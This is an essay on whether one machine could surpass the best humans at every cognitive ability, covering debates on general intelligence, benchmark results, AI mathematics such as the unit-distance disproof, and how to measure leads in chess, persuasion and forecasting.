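Joining specialised programs might make them worse at their specialties. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* gives an example in which machines are scored from 0 to 100 on social, spatial and scientific intelligence. One machine scores (100, 5, 5) and another (5, 100, 5). Ideally, a combination of the two would score (100, 100, 5), but it scores only (21, 21, 5) because the two kinds of intelligence can't easily work together. As with any collection of specialists, this would matter less on separate tests than in work that needs both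 at once.

### Would people always keep some advantage?

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. They argue that no single number can measure how intelligent a system is. Anyone who calculates such a number has to decide how much weight to give each ability, and other reasonable weights would give a different ranking. This is a good objection to calling a machine, for example, twice as intelligent as a person. But it doesn't rule out a machine that is better than a person at every ability on a list, because that machine would rank higher whatever the weights.

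Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that people will probably continue to outperform machines at some things as long as human brains and AI systems work differently. That difference makes it likely that a machine's strengths and weaknesses will not match ours, but even its weakest ability could be better than the best person's. Traditional chess programs, for example, were worse than grandmasters at judging a position but examined so many more positions that they won anyway. Their other reason, that developers may lack the data to train a machine in every human ability, is more convincing for skills that people rarely write down or record.

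The computer scientist Julian Togelius makes a similar argument in *Complementary Intelligence* (2026), where he compares kinds of intelligence to arrows that point in different directions. When asked when AI will surpass human intelligence, he answers that "it did so long time ago, many times, and it never will". Machines have long surpassed people at calculation and factual recall, but he thinks it extremely unlikely that any machine's arrow will point in exactly the same direction as the human one.

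However, a machine can surpass every human even if its abilities are in different proportions from a human's. Suppose the best human score on each of two abilities is 6, and a machine scores 20 on one and 7 on the other. Its scores are much more uneven than those of someone who scored 6 on both, but it beats everyone at both abilities.

A machine's balance of abilities affects how hard it is for the machine to surpass people at its weaker ones. If a machine scores 10 on one ability and 1 on another, and enlarging it raises both scores in proportion, it will not beat a human score of 6 on the second until it exceeds 60 on the first. Developers would probably do better to train the weaker ability directly. Togelius would rather they worked on abilities that people lack, because people want to matter and don't want machines to replace them. That is a reason not to build a machine that surpasses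 everyone, but such a machine could still be possible.

Togelius also imagines a sphere that contains all possible intelligences, each of which can reach only one point on the surface. If the sphere has a radius of 1, one person could score 1 and 0 on two abilities and another could score 0 and 1. No machine inside the sphere could match both people, because it would have to score 1 on both abilities, and the point (1, 1) is 1.41 from the centre. For ten abilities the distance would be 3.16. But this assumes that the same sphere limits both machines and people. A machine with more resources could be outside the human sphere.

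### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes a public disagreement in December 2025 between two of the best-known people in AI over whether general intelligence exists. LeCun said on a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialised and its generality is an illusion. His main example was chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they can't remember or search through enough possible moves.

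Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that the brain is roughly a Turing machine, an idealised computer that could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. He also thought it remarkable that a brain evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess.

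LeCun and three co-authors developed his side of the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They object that people never have unlimited time, memory or attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. In their view, people feel general because they cannot see what they are missing.

Yampolskiy quotes an example from LeCun. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If a surgeon permanently reconnected an infant's fibres in a random order, the brain would receive the same information as before. But LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well, because the visual part of the brain relies on nearby fibres carrying nearby parts of the picture. A program that did not rely on the fibres' order would do equally well with either arrangement.

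Whether a machine could surpass people hardly depends on who is right. If people are specialised, a machine has fewer abilities to match. Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as a goal for AI research, and define it as a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do. In *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, an online discussion, a commenter quotes LeCun as saying that machines will eventually surpass human intelligence "in all domains where humans are intelligent".

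Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that one system should do everything at once. They write that the AI that folds our proteins should not also fold our laundry. Like Kelly and Hoel, they argue that a specialist should beat a generalist with the same resources. They add that a fixed amount of energy divided among infinitely many tasks would leave none for any of them.

But the main lists contain only about 80 narrow human abilities, so each could get a substantial share. A general-purpose machine would also only need to beat the best person, not the best specialised machine. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's specialised program, predicts protein shapes so well that a general system could be much worse and still beat anyone working unaided. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that engineers may combine specialised programs into larger systems. If such a combination counts as one machine, their argument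 is about how to build it, not whether it can exist.

The two sides disagree less about today's technology. Fortune (2026) reported from the World Economic Forum in January that Hassabis and LeCun both said large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, and that Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" it. Around the time of Google's 2026 developer conference, Hassabis nevertheless believed that AGI was possible within five years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*.

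### Tasks that a machine could only match

On some tasks, the best people already perform perfectly, so a machine can equal them but not surpass them. Many people play noughts and crosses without ever making a losing move, for example, and even a perfect machine could only draw against them. The same limit applies to any test on which someone gets full marks.

Sometimes only the test has this ceiling. If several people spell every word on a list correctly, researchers can use harder words, measure speed, or count mistakes over a million words. But noughts and crosses has no harder version that is still the same game. For such tasks, the claim can only be that a machine could match every human.

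Other tasks measure success by how closely a machine resembles a person. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a test of whether an AI system's voice sounds natural rather than robotic. Once listeners can't tell the voice from a person's, it has little room to improve. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in written conversation, has the same limit. A machine that answered much better than any human might even do worse, because the judge would notice that it wasn't human.

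The people a task is for might also care whether a human does it. Yampolskiy begins with the novelist Robert Heinlein's list of what a human being should be able to do, which includes solving equations, comforting the dying and dying gallantly. A machine might choose better words for a dying patient than most people would, but the patient may want the company of someone who will also die one day, and more computing power would not change that. Researchers can still test the cognitive abilities involved, such as judging what the patient feels, without asking whether the patient would prefer a person.

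### Abilities that need a body

Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, attribute the current limits of chatbots to their lack of a body and apparent lack of awareness. A chatbot cannot thread a needle because it has no hands, but developers could use the same model to control a robot. Threading a needle would then test the robot's sensors and motors as well as the model's intelligence. This is why Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch.

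Togelius writes that robots are far behind other kinds of AI and struggle with tasks as simple as using door handles. This is an observation, not a score on a test that people have also taken. To compare robots with people, researchers could give both the same dexterity tests, such as putting pegs into holes as quickly as possible.

These abilities don't by definition require living tissue, so better robots could in principle surpass people at them too. But a robot that beat the best surgeon, pianist and wine taster would need hardware for each skill. Adding hardware to a robot is much harder than adding a program to a computer, partly because extra limbs and sensors could get in one another's way.

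### Where AI systems fell behind in 2025

Hendrycks and colleagues graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, on ten abilities worth ten points each. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, nine points for general knowledge and seven for reasoning about new problems. It did much worse on other things that most people find easy:

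| Ability | Example of a test | GPT-5's points |
|---|---|---|
| Storing new long-term memories | Recalling a conversation from the day before | 0 of 10 |
| Reacting and comparing quickly | Naming the colour of an image as fast as possible | 0 of 7 |
| Not making up facts | Noticing that Napoleon never campaigned in South Africa | 0 of 4 |
| Visual working memory | Answering questions about a long film | 1 of 4 |
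| Judging speech sounds, rhythm and music | Saying whether two invented words rhyme | 0 of 3 |
| Auditory working memory | Deciding whether two sequences of notes are the same | 0 of 2 |
| Visual reasoning | Recognising a shape after someone has rotated it | 0 of 2 |
| Adapting to unstated rules | Learning how to sort cards from being told "right" or "wrong" | 0 of 1 |

The main objection in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) is that an average hides these weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly warn that a system scoring 90% overall but lacking long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. GPT-5's worst score was zero, and the worst score matters more than the average when judging whether a machine is better at every ability.

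The reasons for the zeros differ. GPT-5 lost speed points partly because it processed images and sound slowly, which faster hardware or a more efficient model could fix. Its full ten points for mathematics do not show how it compared with the best mathematicians, because the scale stops at the level of a highly proficient educated adult.

The memory problem arises because a language model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so it does not learn from a conversation as a person does. In April 2026 Togelius compared language models to the main character of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and leaves himself notes. Software can similarly save summaries of earlier conversations and add them to the model's input later.

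Researchers disagree about whether such notes should count. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long inputs and external search as workarounds that create an illusion of generality, and suggest that a real solution might continually adjust a model's parameters. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and judge what it achieves rather than how. Their approach makes more sense for the claim that a machine could surpass people. A system that uses notes to remember last week's conversation better than any person has surpassed people at that task. Notes may be less useful for skills that people learn by practice and can't easily put into words.

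### Newer results

The GPT-5 profile is out of date, but the Center for AI Safety's *A Definition of AGI* website still gives headline scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. More recent models have taken ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether an AI system can work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar, game-like environment. This ability is close to the one measured by the adaptation test on which GPT-5 scored zero.

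ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the benchmark and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize also reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces of the models' attempts to see how they reached those scores.

Both scores fit Togelius's remark in April 2026 that language models were atrociously bad at video games unless the game was very well known and they had elaborate software to help them. But two models' scores don't reliably predict what later models can do, because AI systems have improved quickly at unfamiliar problems. GPT-4 scored zero out of ten for reasoning about new problems, and GPT-5 scored seven.

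For some abilities, the tests aren't yet good enough to show whether AI systems lag behind people. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the tests available for attention, learning, social understanding and metacognition, which includes knowing when one's own answer is likely to be wrong. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* announced a contest to design tests for five abilities, along with a plan to give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults. This would show how AI systems compare with ordinary people, but researchers would still need to test the most exceptional people to find out whether a machine had surpassed everyone.

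## Could one machine combine ways of reasoning that no person combines?

Work that needs several abilities at once may also need several modes of reasoning. These are ways of representing and working on a problem, such as picturing it, manipulating symbols or searching through cases.

For example, the sums 1, 1 + 3, 1 + 3 + 5 and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 come to 1, 4, 9 and 16, which are all square numbers. Trying cases like this suggests a rule but can't prove it. A picture shows why the rule holds. Adding three dots along two sides of a single dot makes a 2 × 2 square, and adding five more along two sides of that makes a 3 × 3 square. Each new border needs the next odd number of dots. Symbols can also prove the rule. If the first n odd numbers are written in a row and again underneath in reverse order, each of the n columns adds up to 2n, so the two rows together make 2n² and one row makes n². The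 symbolic method also works for sums such as 2 + 5 + 8 + 11, which don't make squares.

### Picture thinkers and symbol thinkers

For a book published in 1945, the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard asked other mathematicians how they worked. Most who replied said they thought in vague images and avoided words, and even precise algebraic signs, until late in the work. Albert Einstein described visual and muscular sensations. George Pólya, by contrast, said the decisive idea often came to him together with a well-chosen word. These self-descriptions may be inaccurate.

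The Soviet psychologist Vadim Krutetskii watched mathematically gifted schoolchildren solve problems. He called those who preferred words and logic "analytic", those who preferred pictures "geometric", and those who used both "harmonic". This differs from the division between object and spatial visualisers, who both use pictures. Of nine children he described individually, five were analytic, one was geometric, two were harmonic and one fitted no type.

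A person can prefer one way of reasoning and still be capable of another. The mathematician Terence Tao had well-developed spatial ability as a child, but usually chose verbal and logical methods for mathematical problems.

### Having, choosing and combining

A machine with several modes of reasoning may gain little from them unless it can choose a suitable one and use more than one on the same problem. The choice matters because step-by-step reasoning makes language models worse at some tasks.

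Suppose a problem has two steps. Picturing the problem works 90% of the time on step 1 and 20% on step 2, while using symbols works 20% of the time on step 1 and 90% on step 2. Someone who uses only one of these methods will solve the problem 18% of the time, whichever they choose. Someone who pictures step 1 and then switches to symbols will solve it 81% of the time. If they make a mistake a fifth of the time when turning the picture into symbols, that falls to 65%.

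The Technium's *Three Modes of Cognition* (2026) gives a different list: reasoning from knowledge, a sense of how the physical world behaves, and continuous learning. These are broad abilities more than alternative ways to solve a problem. According to the essay, written in February, AI systems had only some of the physical sense and lacked continuous learning, so they could not yet combine all three.

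### Why few people combine distant skills

The economist Benjamin Jones argued in *The Burden of Knowledge and the “Death of the Renaissance Man”* (2009) that each generation of inventors has more to learn before reaching the frontier of a field. Inventors can respond by studying longer or specialising more narrowly, and narrow specialists need teams. In a large set of American patent records, Jones found that inventors were becoming older at their first patent, more specialised and more likely to work in teams. Cheaper travel and communication could also explain the growth of teams, but inventors specialised more and worked in larger teams in fields with more to learn, as Jones's theory predicts.

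Specialists can miss discoveries that depend on combining findings from different fields. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson compared two sets of medical papers. One set reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold, often have unusually thick blood. The other reported that fish oil makes blood thinner. The two sets did not cite each other, and apparently nobody had put the findings together. Swanson proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, and a small trial later found that it helped those whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease.

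The number of possible pairings between fields grows much faster than the number of fields. Someone who has mastered five fields can look for connections in ten pairs. A machine that knew 100 fields well could look in 4,950, although most of those pairs would probably be no use for a given problem.

### What teams gain and lose

A team of 100 specialists, one from each field, also covers all 100 fields. But if each member talked to every other for an hour, each would spend 99 hours talking, and an hour is too short to learn what another field's methods can do. The team would also have to recognise which member is right.

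Groups can beat their best member when a correct idea is easy to check. Laughlin, Hatch and colleagues (2006) gave students a code-breaking puzzle in which ten letters stood for the digits 0 to 9. Groups of three, four or five did better than the best of the same number of people working alone, while pairs did only as well as the better of two people working alone.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of groups in which each member had a different part of the evidence. They found that these groups were eight times less likely to reach the right answer than groups in which everyone had all the information, even though both had the same facts in total. People tend to discuss what they all already know. This is the strongest evidence that putting knowledge in one mind could be better than pooling it among several.

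Teams of AI models have similar problems. *When Models Choose the Question* (2026) cites research in which populations of models developed shared biases, and other work linking dense communication to premature agreement when teams generate scientific ideas. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026), however, argues that a large enough group of ordinary agents could in theory match a single "super-agent" with perfect knowledge. That is plausible if the members make independent mistakes and are right more often than not, but it doesn't follow if the problem needs an idea that none of them has.

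### How machines combine modes

DeepMind's 2017 Go program, AlphaGo Zero, combined learned judgement with search. A neural network gave each move in a position a probability and estimated who was winning. A search program then explored the most promising moves, used the network to judge the positions they led to, and revised its choice. During training, the network learned to predict the moves the search had chosen, which made the next search better.

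DeepMind also tested the network without the search. On the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings, the full system reached 5,185 and the network alone 3,055. At that difference, the network alone should win about one game in 200,000 against the full system. Search without judgement is also impractical, because a Go position has around 250 legal moves and looking only four moves ahead means examining about 4 billion sequences. Strong human players also combine intuition with calculation.

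Geometry allows a clearer comparison because several research groups have tried different methods on the same 30 olympiad problems. In Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024), one program deduces everything it can from the known facts. If that doesn't solve the problem, a language model adds a point or line to the diagram, and the deduction program runs again. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) then tried Wu's method, an older technique that turns geometry into algebra.

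| Method | Problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Deduction alone | 14 |
| Algebra alone | 15 |
| Either deduction or algebra | 21 |
| Deduction with a language model | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry or algebra | 27 |

Algebra raised AlphaGeometry's total from 25 to 27 by solving two problems that AlphaGeometry had missed. Having an extra method was enough for this gain, since no single problem needed both. The language model and the deduction program, however, worked together on the same problems. The language model could not prove the theorems itself, but its suggestions let the deduction program solve 11 more problems.

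Language models can also work with a proof checker. The model writes a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each logical step, and tries again if the computer rejects it. Suppose only 1% of a model's attempts at a theorem are correct. In 500 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is correct is 99%, and the checker will find it. Without the checker, someone who picked an attempt at random would have a correct proof only 1% of the time. A person still has to confirm that the statement in Lean means what the mathematician intended, because the checker can't check that.

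Many models can write and run computer code while they reason. OpenAI reported in April 2025 that its model o4-mini scored 92.7% on a mathematics competition without running code and 99.5% with it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Imagine while Reasoning in Space*, trained a model to draw the situation after each move in simple navigation puzzles. On easier puzzles, drawing worked about as well as describing the moves in words. It worked clearly better on a puzzle where the model had to avoid holes in the ice and its written descriptions often put the holes in the wrong place.

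People can also use computers and draw diagrams, so a person with the right equipment could reason in any of these combinations. A machine's main advantage is that it can switch between ways of reasoning thousands of times on one problem without getting tired.

### Outplaying the people who supplied the data

Language models learn largely by imitating text that people wrote. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, used chess to test whether such models can do better than the best of the people they imitate. They trained small language models to predict the next move in written records of online games, without giving them the rules or showing them the board. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500.

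The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 each reached a rating of about 1500. A player rated 1500 would score about 95% against one rated 1000. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them.

The improvement depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most probable output. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position, while the other 60% split equally among six different blunders. A model that copies these frequencies will play the best move 40% of the time. At a temperature near zero, it will in effect take a vote among the players and always play the most common move, which here is the best one. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, a model can't outperform the best player by copying the frequencies exactly, but sometimes can by playing the most common move.

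Voting fails if players share a weakness. If the 60% in the example had all fallen into the same trap, the model would fall into it every time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weak players' mistakes are varied and tend to cancel out, while players rated up to 1500 make more similar choices. Their data fit this, because the stronger group's moves in common positions were less varied. But they had only three groups, and a small model that isn't shown the board might not get much above 1500 whatever games it is trained on.

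Averaging out errors can only help a model find moves that people already play, so Zhang and colleagues say their result is not evidence that a model can produce solutions beyond what a human expert could produce. Search, by contrast, can find a strong move that no human player would consider, and winning games shows that the move is good.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguished averaging from two other ways a model could surpass its teachers. They invented many facts about fictional people and places, wrote programs to act as experts who each knew some of those facts, and trained models on the text the programs produced.

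When the experts made independent mistakes, a model trained on 100 of them averaged out the mistakes and got over 80% of the facts right, although each expert got only 20% right. When the experts had different specialities, the model could get almost everything right even if each expert knew only 1% of the facts, as long as they wrote mostly about what they knew.

The hardest questions required combining two facts when no single expert knew both. For example, one expert might know who founded a company and another where that person was born, and the question would ask for the founder's birthplace. Swanson's discovery had the same form, with thick blood as the link between Raynaud's and fish oil. The model had learned nearly all the individual facts but answered only 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple guessing shortcuts. When it could write down the intermediate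 fact first, it answered over 60% correctly.

A model that has stored all the facts may therefore still fail to connect them. The model in this experiment had only 1 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better, although Abreu and colleagues saw little benefit from size in early tests. Their questions also made it obvious that there was a connection to find, whereas Swanson had to notice that two sets of papers were related before he could ask about them.

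### Simulated debate inside one model

A single model might provide some of the benefits of a team. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, compared the written reasoning of two models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with that of similar models without this training. They used another language model to find signs of conversation in the reasoning on 8,262 problems. Even after they adjusted for length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 35 percentage points more likely than its counterpart's to include a question followed by its answer, and 21 points more likely to include a shift to a different point of view.

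To test whether this helps, Kim and colleagues altered a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 as it solved arithmetic puzzles. A typical puzzle is to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They found a pattern of internal activity that usually accompanies expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". Strengthening this pattern raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and weakening it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

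This is good evidence that the pattern affects accuracy, but weaker evidence that debate does. Strengthening a random conversational pattern raised accuracy only about 4 points more than strengthening a random pattern unrelated to conversation. Strengthening the surprise pattern also made the model check its answers nearly six more times per puzzle. A model that writes "wait" and checks its arithmetic may improve for the same reason a person would, without simulating two people.

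Kim and colleagues also trained small models on worked solutions before rewarding them for correct answers. They trained some models on dialogues and others on monologues about the same problems. After 40 steps of training with rewards, a model prepared with dialogues got 38% of puzzles right and one prepared with monologues got 28%. In a second family of models, the figures after 150 steps were 40% and 18%. However, a model from the first family that had no preparation eventually caught up with the one prepared with dialogues.

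As that unprepared model learned, questions and disagreements became more common, but reconciling different views hardly increased. Kim and colleagues take this to mean that the approaches competed more than they combined. The voices also share one model's knowledge, so an argument between them can catch mistakes but can't supply a fact the model never learned. These experiments used models with 3 billion parameters on simple tasks, and Kim and colleagues leave open how far the findings apply to larger systems.

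### A proof that joined geometry and number theory

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a 1946 conjecture. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly 1 unit apart. Nine mathematicians then checked the proof, simplified it and commented on it (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*).

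In a square grid with a spacing of 1, most points have four neighbours at distance 1. Erdős did better by choosing a distance that occurs in more directions and rescaling the grid to make it the unit. For example, any point well inside a large grid has 12 others at distance 5, because moving 3 across and 4 up gives the same distance as moving 5 along. Finding the distances that occur in the most directions is a problem in number theory, so Erdős's construction already connected the two fields. He believed nobody could do much better.

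The AI proof replaces the whole numbers behind the grid with larger systems called number fields. The natural way is to choose one number field and take more and more points from it. Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains that this gives the same result as Erdős's grid, so it offers no sign that changing the field would help. The AI proof instead keeps the limits on size fixed and uses an infinite sequence of increasingly complicated fields, which a theorem from the 1960s provides. It constructs the points in a space of many dimensions and then projects them onto the plane.

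The number of pairs then grows at least as fast as n^(1+ε), where ε is a fixed number above zero. Erdős had thought this impossible. The short version of the proof gives an ε of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. According to The Decoder, Sawin puts the gain at about 1% more pairs for each doubling of the number of points, which would make ε about 0.014. The exact growth rate is still unknown, because the best upper limit, from 1984, grows as n^(4/3).

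The mathematicians who checked the proof agree that it applies serious number theory to a geometric problem. Thomas Bloom thinks people had missed the proof because a good mathematician would have had to spend a long time on the problem, try to disprove what nearly everyone believed, expect number fields to help, and know the right theory. If one suitable mathematician in ten met each condition, independently of the others, one in 10,000 would meet all four. Daniel Litt suggests that specialisation may have kept mathematicians from finding some good results, which fits Jones's argument about inventors.

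But people could have combined these ideas too. Other mathematicians had already used sequences of number fields to pack spheres and design codes. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had briefly tried to build a counterexample from number fields, but avoided making the fields more complex because such attempts are hard to follow and often fail. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the right group of experts would have found a counterexample if asked to look for one, though nobody had a particular reason to assemble them. W. T. Gowers thinks AI's advantages here are that it has encyclopaedic knowledge and doesn't have to worry about time. He thinks people probably needed more surprising ideas to prove the closely related distinct-distances conjecture.

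The proof is good evidence that a machine can connect areas of knowledge that few people combine, but weaker evidence that it can combine very different ways of thinking. It is written in words and symbols, and nothing in the mathematicians' account suggests that the model needed to picture the points.

### The October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. They covered 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation of about 4,000 problems (International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*). A day later, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

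These results are OpenAI's claims, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says nobody has independently verified them. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says an advisory group of mathematicians confirmed them, but also that mathematicians still need to assess them. International Business Times reports that the group has not endorsed them. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* says the group's role was to advise on how to publish such work.

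About 42% of the main results have versions in Lean, which lets a computer check their logic, but Techno-Science points out that this doesn't establish that they are new or important. OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from one prompt to a single AI agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results.

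The manuscripts cover many branches of mathematics, but individual proofs may not connect distant ones. To find out, mathematicians could list the fields each verified proof draws theorems from and compare those lists with lists for human proofs of similar results. If the AI proofs regularly drew on fields that human authors in the area hardly ever cite, that would be much stronger evidence than the unit-distance proof alone. OpenAI would also need to publish failed attempts, because a model that tries thousands of problems may find a few surprising connections without being good at finding them.

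## How far above the best humans could a machine's performance go?

A machine that surpassed every person at a task could be slightly ahead or so far ahead that nobody could usefully compete with it. The size of the lead depends partly on the scale used to measure it, as chess shows. Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, was rated 2804 on the December 2026 list of FIDE, the international chess federation, according to Sportal.bg's *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна* (2026). Fabiano Caruana was second with 2792. Stockfish, the strongest chess program that runs on ordinary processors, was rated an estimated 3650 in November.

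On a single list, Stockfish, Carlsen and Caruana would rank first, second and third, but Stockfish would be 846 points ahead of Carlsen, and Carlsen only 12 ahead of Caruana. Ranks don't show the size of those gaps, and neither do prizes. Most of the changes on the December list came from one event, which also included faster forms of chess. Alireza Firouzja won $80,000 for coming first in it, but his classical rating fell by a point.

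### What an 846-point lead means

Chess ratings use the Elo system, in which a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If one player is rated D points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A rating lead of 12 points gives an expected score of 51.7%, and a lead of 846 gives 99.24%. Carlsen could therefore expect about 0.76 points from 100 games against Stockfish, or roughly three draws and 197 losses in 200 games. At his peak rating of 2882 in May 2014, the highest any person has reached, he could have expected about 1.2 points from 100 games.

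Chess ratings have no upper limit, but expected scores can't exceed 100%, so how large an improvement looks depends on the opponent. A new program rated 400 points above Stockfish would have ten times Stockfish's odds against Carlsen, but its expected score against him would be 99.92%, compared with Stockfish's 99.24%. Against Stockfish, the new program would be expected to score 91%.

Draws complicate this further. Schröder's *Diary STC rating list* reports a test in which a January 2026 version of Stockfish played 27,000 games against other programs, winning 8,937, drawing 16,705 and losing 1,358. Its score of 64% is equivalent to a lead of about 100 rating points. If the draws are left out, Stockfish won 87% of the remaining games, which would be equivalent to a lead of about 327 points. DeepMind's AlphaZero also scored 64% in a 100-game match against an older Stockfish in 2017, but it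 won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

If chess is a draw with perfect play, as most experts believe, then no player can beat a perfect opponent, just as in noughts and crosses. As programs improve, more of their games against each other end in draws, and their ratings get closer together. A program's rating could therefore stop rising because there was little room left for better play, rather than because its developers had run out of ideas.

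The more serious problem is that Carlsen and Stockfish got their ratings in separate pools. Ratings only compare players within the same pool, as the chess website Lichess explains. Programs get theirs by playing other programs, and nobody has recently run enough games between programs and grandmasters to align the two scales. Even among programs, ratings differ from list to list. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 in one chess variant and 3829 in another. If the human and program scales were misaligned by up to 200 points in either direction, Carlsen's expected score from 100 games could be anywhere from about 0.24 to 2.4 points.

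A handicap match avoids some of these problems. In 2014 Hikaru Nakamura, then rated fifth in the world, played four games against Stockfish 5. He had help from an older chess program in two of them and started a pawn ahead in the other two. Stockfish still won 3–1. Four games are far too few for a precise estimate, and Stockfish has improved much since. But handicaps are a good way to measure large leads, because each game provides more information when the contest is close than when the stronger side nearly always wins. A result such as "equal when the program starts a rook down" can also be understood without reference to rating pools.

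### Faster code and larger donations

Anthropic reports that one of its Claude models made a piece of training code run 52 times as fast. (Training code is the program that adjusts a neural network's parameters.) A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the same code run four times as fast. The comparison looks very different on different scales:

| Measure | Skilled person | Claude |
|---|---|---|
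| Speed compared with the original code | 4 times | 52 times |
| Time for a job that originally took 52 hours | 13 hours | 1 hour |
| Share of the running time removed | 75% | 98% |
| Number of times the speed doubled | 2 | 5.7 |

Claude's code was 13 times as fast as the person's but saved only about 1.3 times as much running time. The 13-fold difference matters more to a company that wants to train as many models as possible on the same computers, while the 12 hours saved matter more to someone waiting for a single job to finish.

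Neither figure measures Claude's lead over the best humans. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up, but a world expert with a month might get much further. The size of any speed-up also depends on how inefficient the original code was. Anthropic was reporting on its own model, so an independent test with several human experts and no fixed stopping point would be more convincing.

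In June 2026, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford University reported that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money.

That is a large lead in something that people do for a living, but a ratio can be misleading when the starting figure is small. Raising an average donation from 10p to 30p and raising it from £10 to £30 are both threefold increases. A ratio also has less room to grow when people already do well. If canvassers persuaded 40% of people to give, no machine could persuade three times as many. Many people are also glad to donate to charity, so a lead in that task doesn't show that a machine would be equally far ahead at persuading people to do something they would regret.

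### How much room is there in forecasting?

Forecasting has a clearer limit. Researchers often measure accuracy with the Brier score. A forecast that gives an event a probability of p scores 2(1 − p)² if the event happens and 2p² if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, and always saying 50% gives 0.5.

Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, uses results from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project to estimate how far a machine might surpass people. The project asked thousands of volunteers questions such as whether Greece would still be in the European Union on a certain date. The best volunteers, known as superforecasters, had a Brier score (where lower is better) of 0.25 at the end of the first year, compared with 0.37 for the others, and reached 0.07 by the end of the second. Someone who always gave the correct answer a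 probability of 57% would score 0.37, while 65% would give 0.25 and 81% would give 0.07. Part of the improvement may have come from easier questions in the second year.

No machine could beat a score of 0.07 by more than 0.07, because a perfect score is 0. In practice the possible lead is smaller, because even someone who knew the exact odds of every event would make errors. On events with a 90% chance of happening, they would average 0.18, since one event in ten would not happen. People can score 0.07 only if most of the questions are fairly predictable by the time they answer. A fair contest therefore has to give people and machines the same questions on the same days. Otherwise, a machine could look superhuman just because it answered easier questions or answered them later.

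A small lead in Brier score could still be valuable. Suppose two rival insurers price the same risks and one estimates the odds slightly better. That insurer can undercut its rival on safe customers and leave the rival with the risky ones. How much money it makes this way depends on how many policies it sells, which the Brier score doesn't measure.

### Sotala on expertise and simulation

Sotala begins with research on human experts. An experienced firefighter who sees a typical garage fire usually knows what to do without comparing options. In an unfamiliar situation, such as rescuing someone from an awkward place, the firefighter imagines attaching a harness in different ways and works out whether each would injure the person. Expertise therefore depends on recognising patterns and mentally simulating what would happen next.

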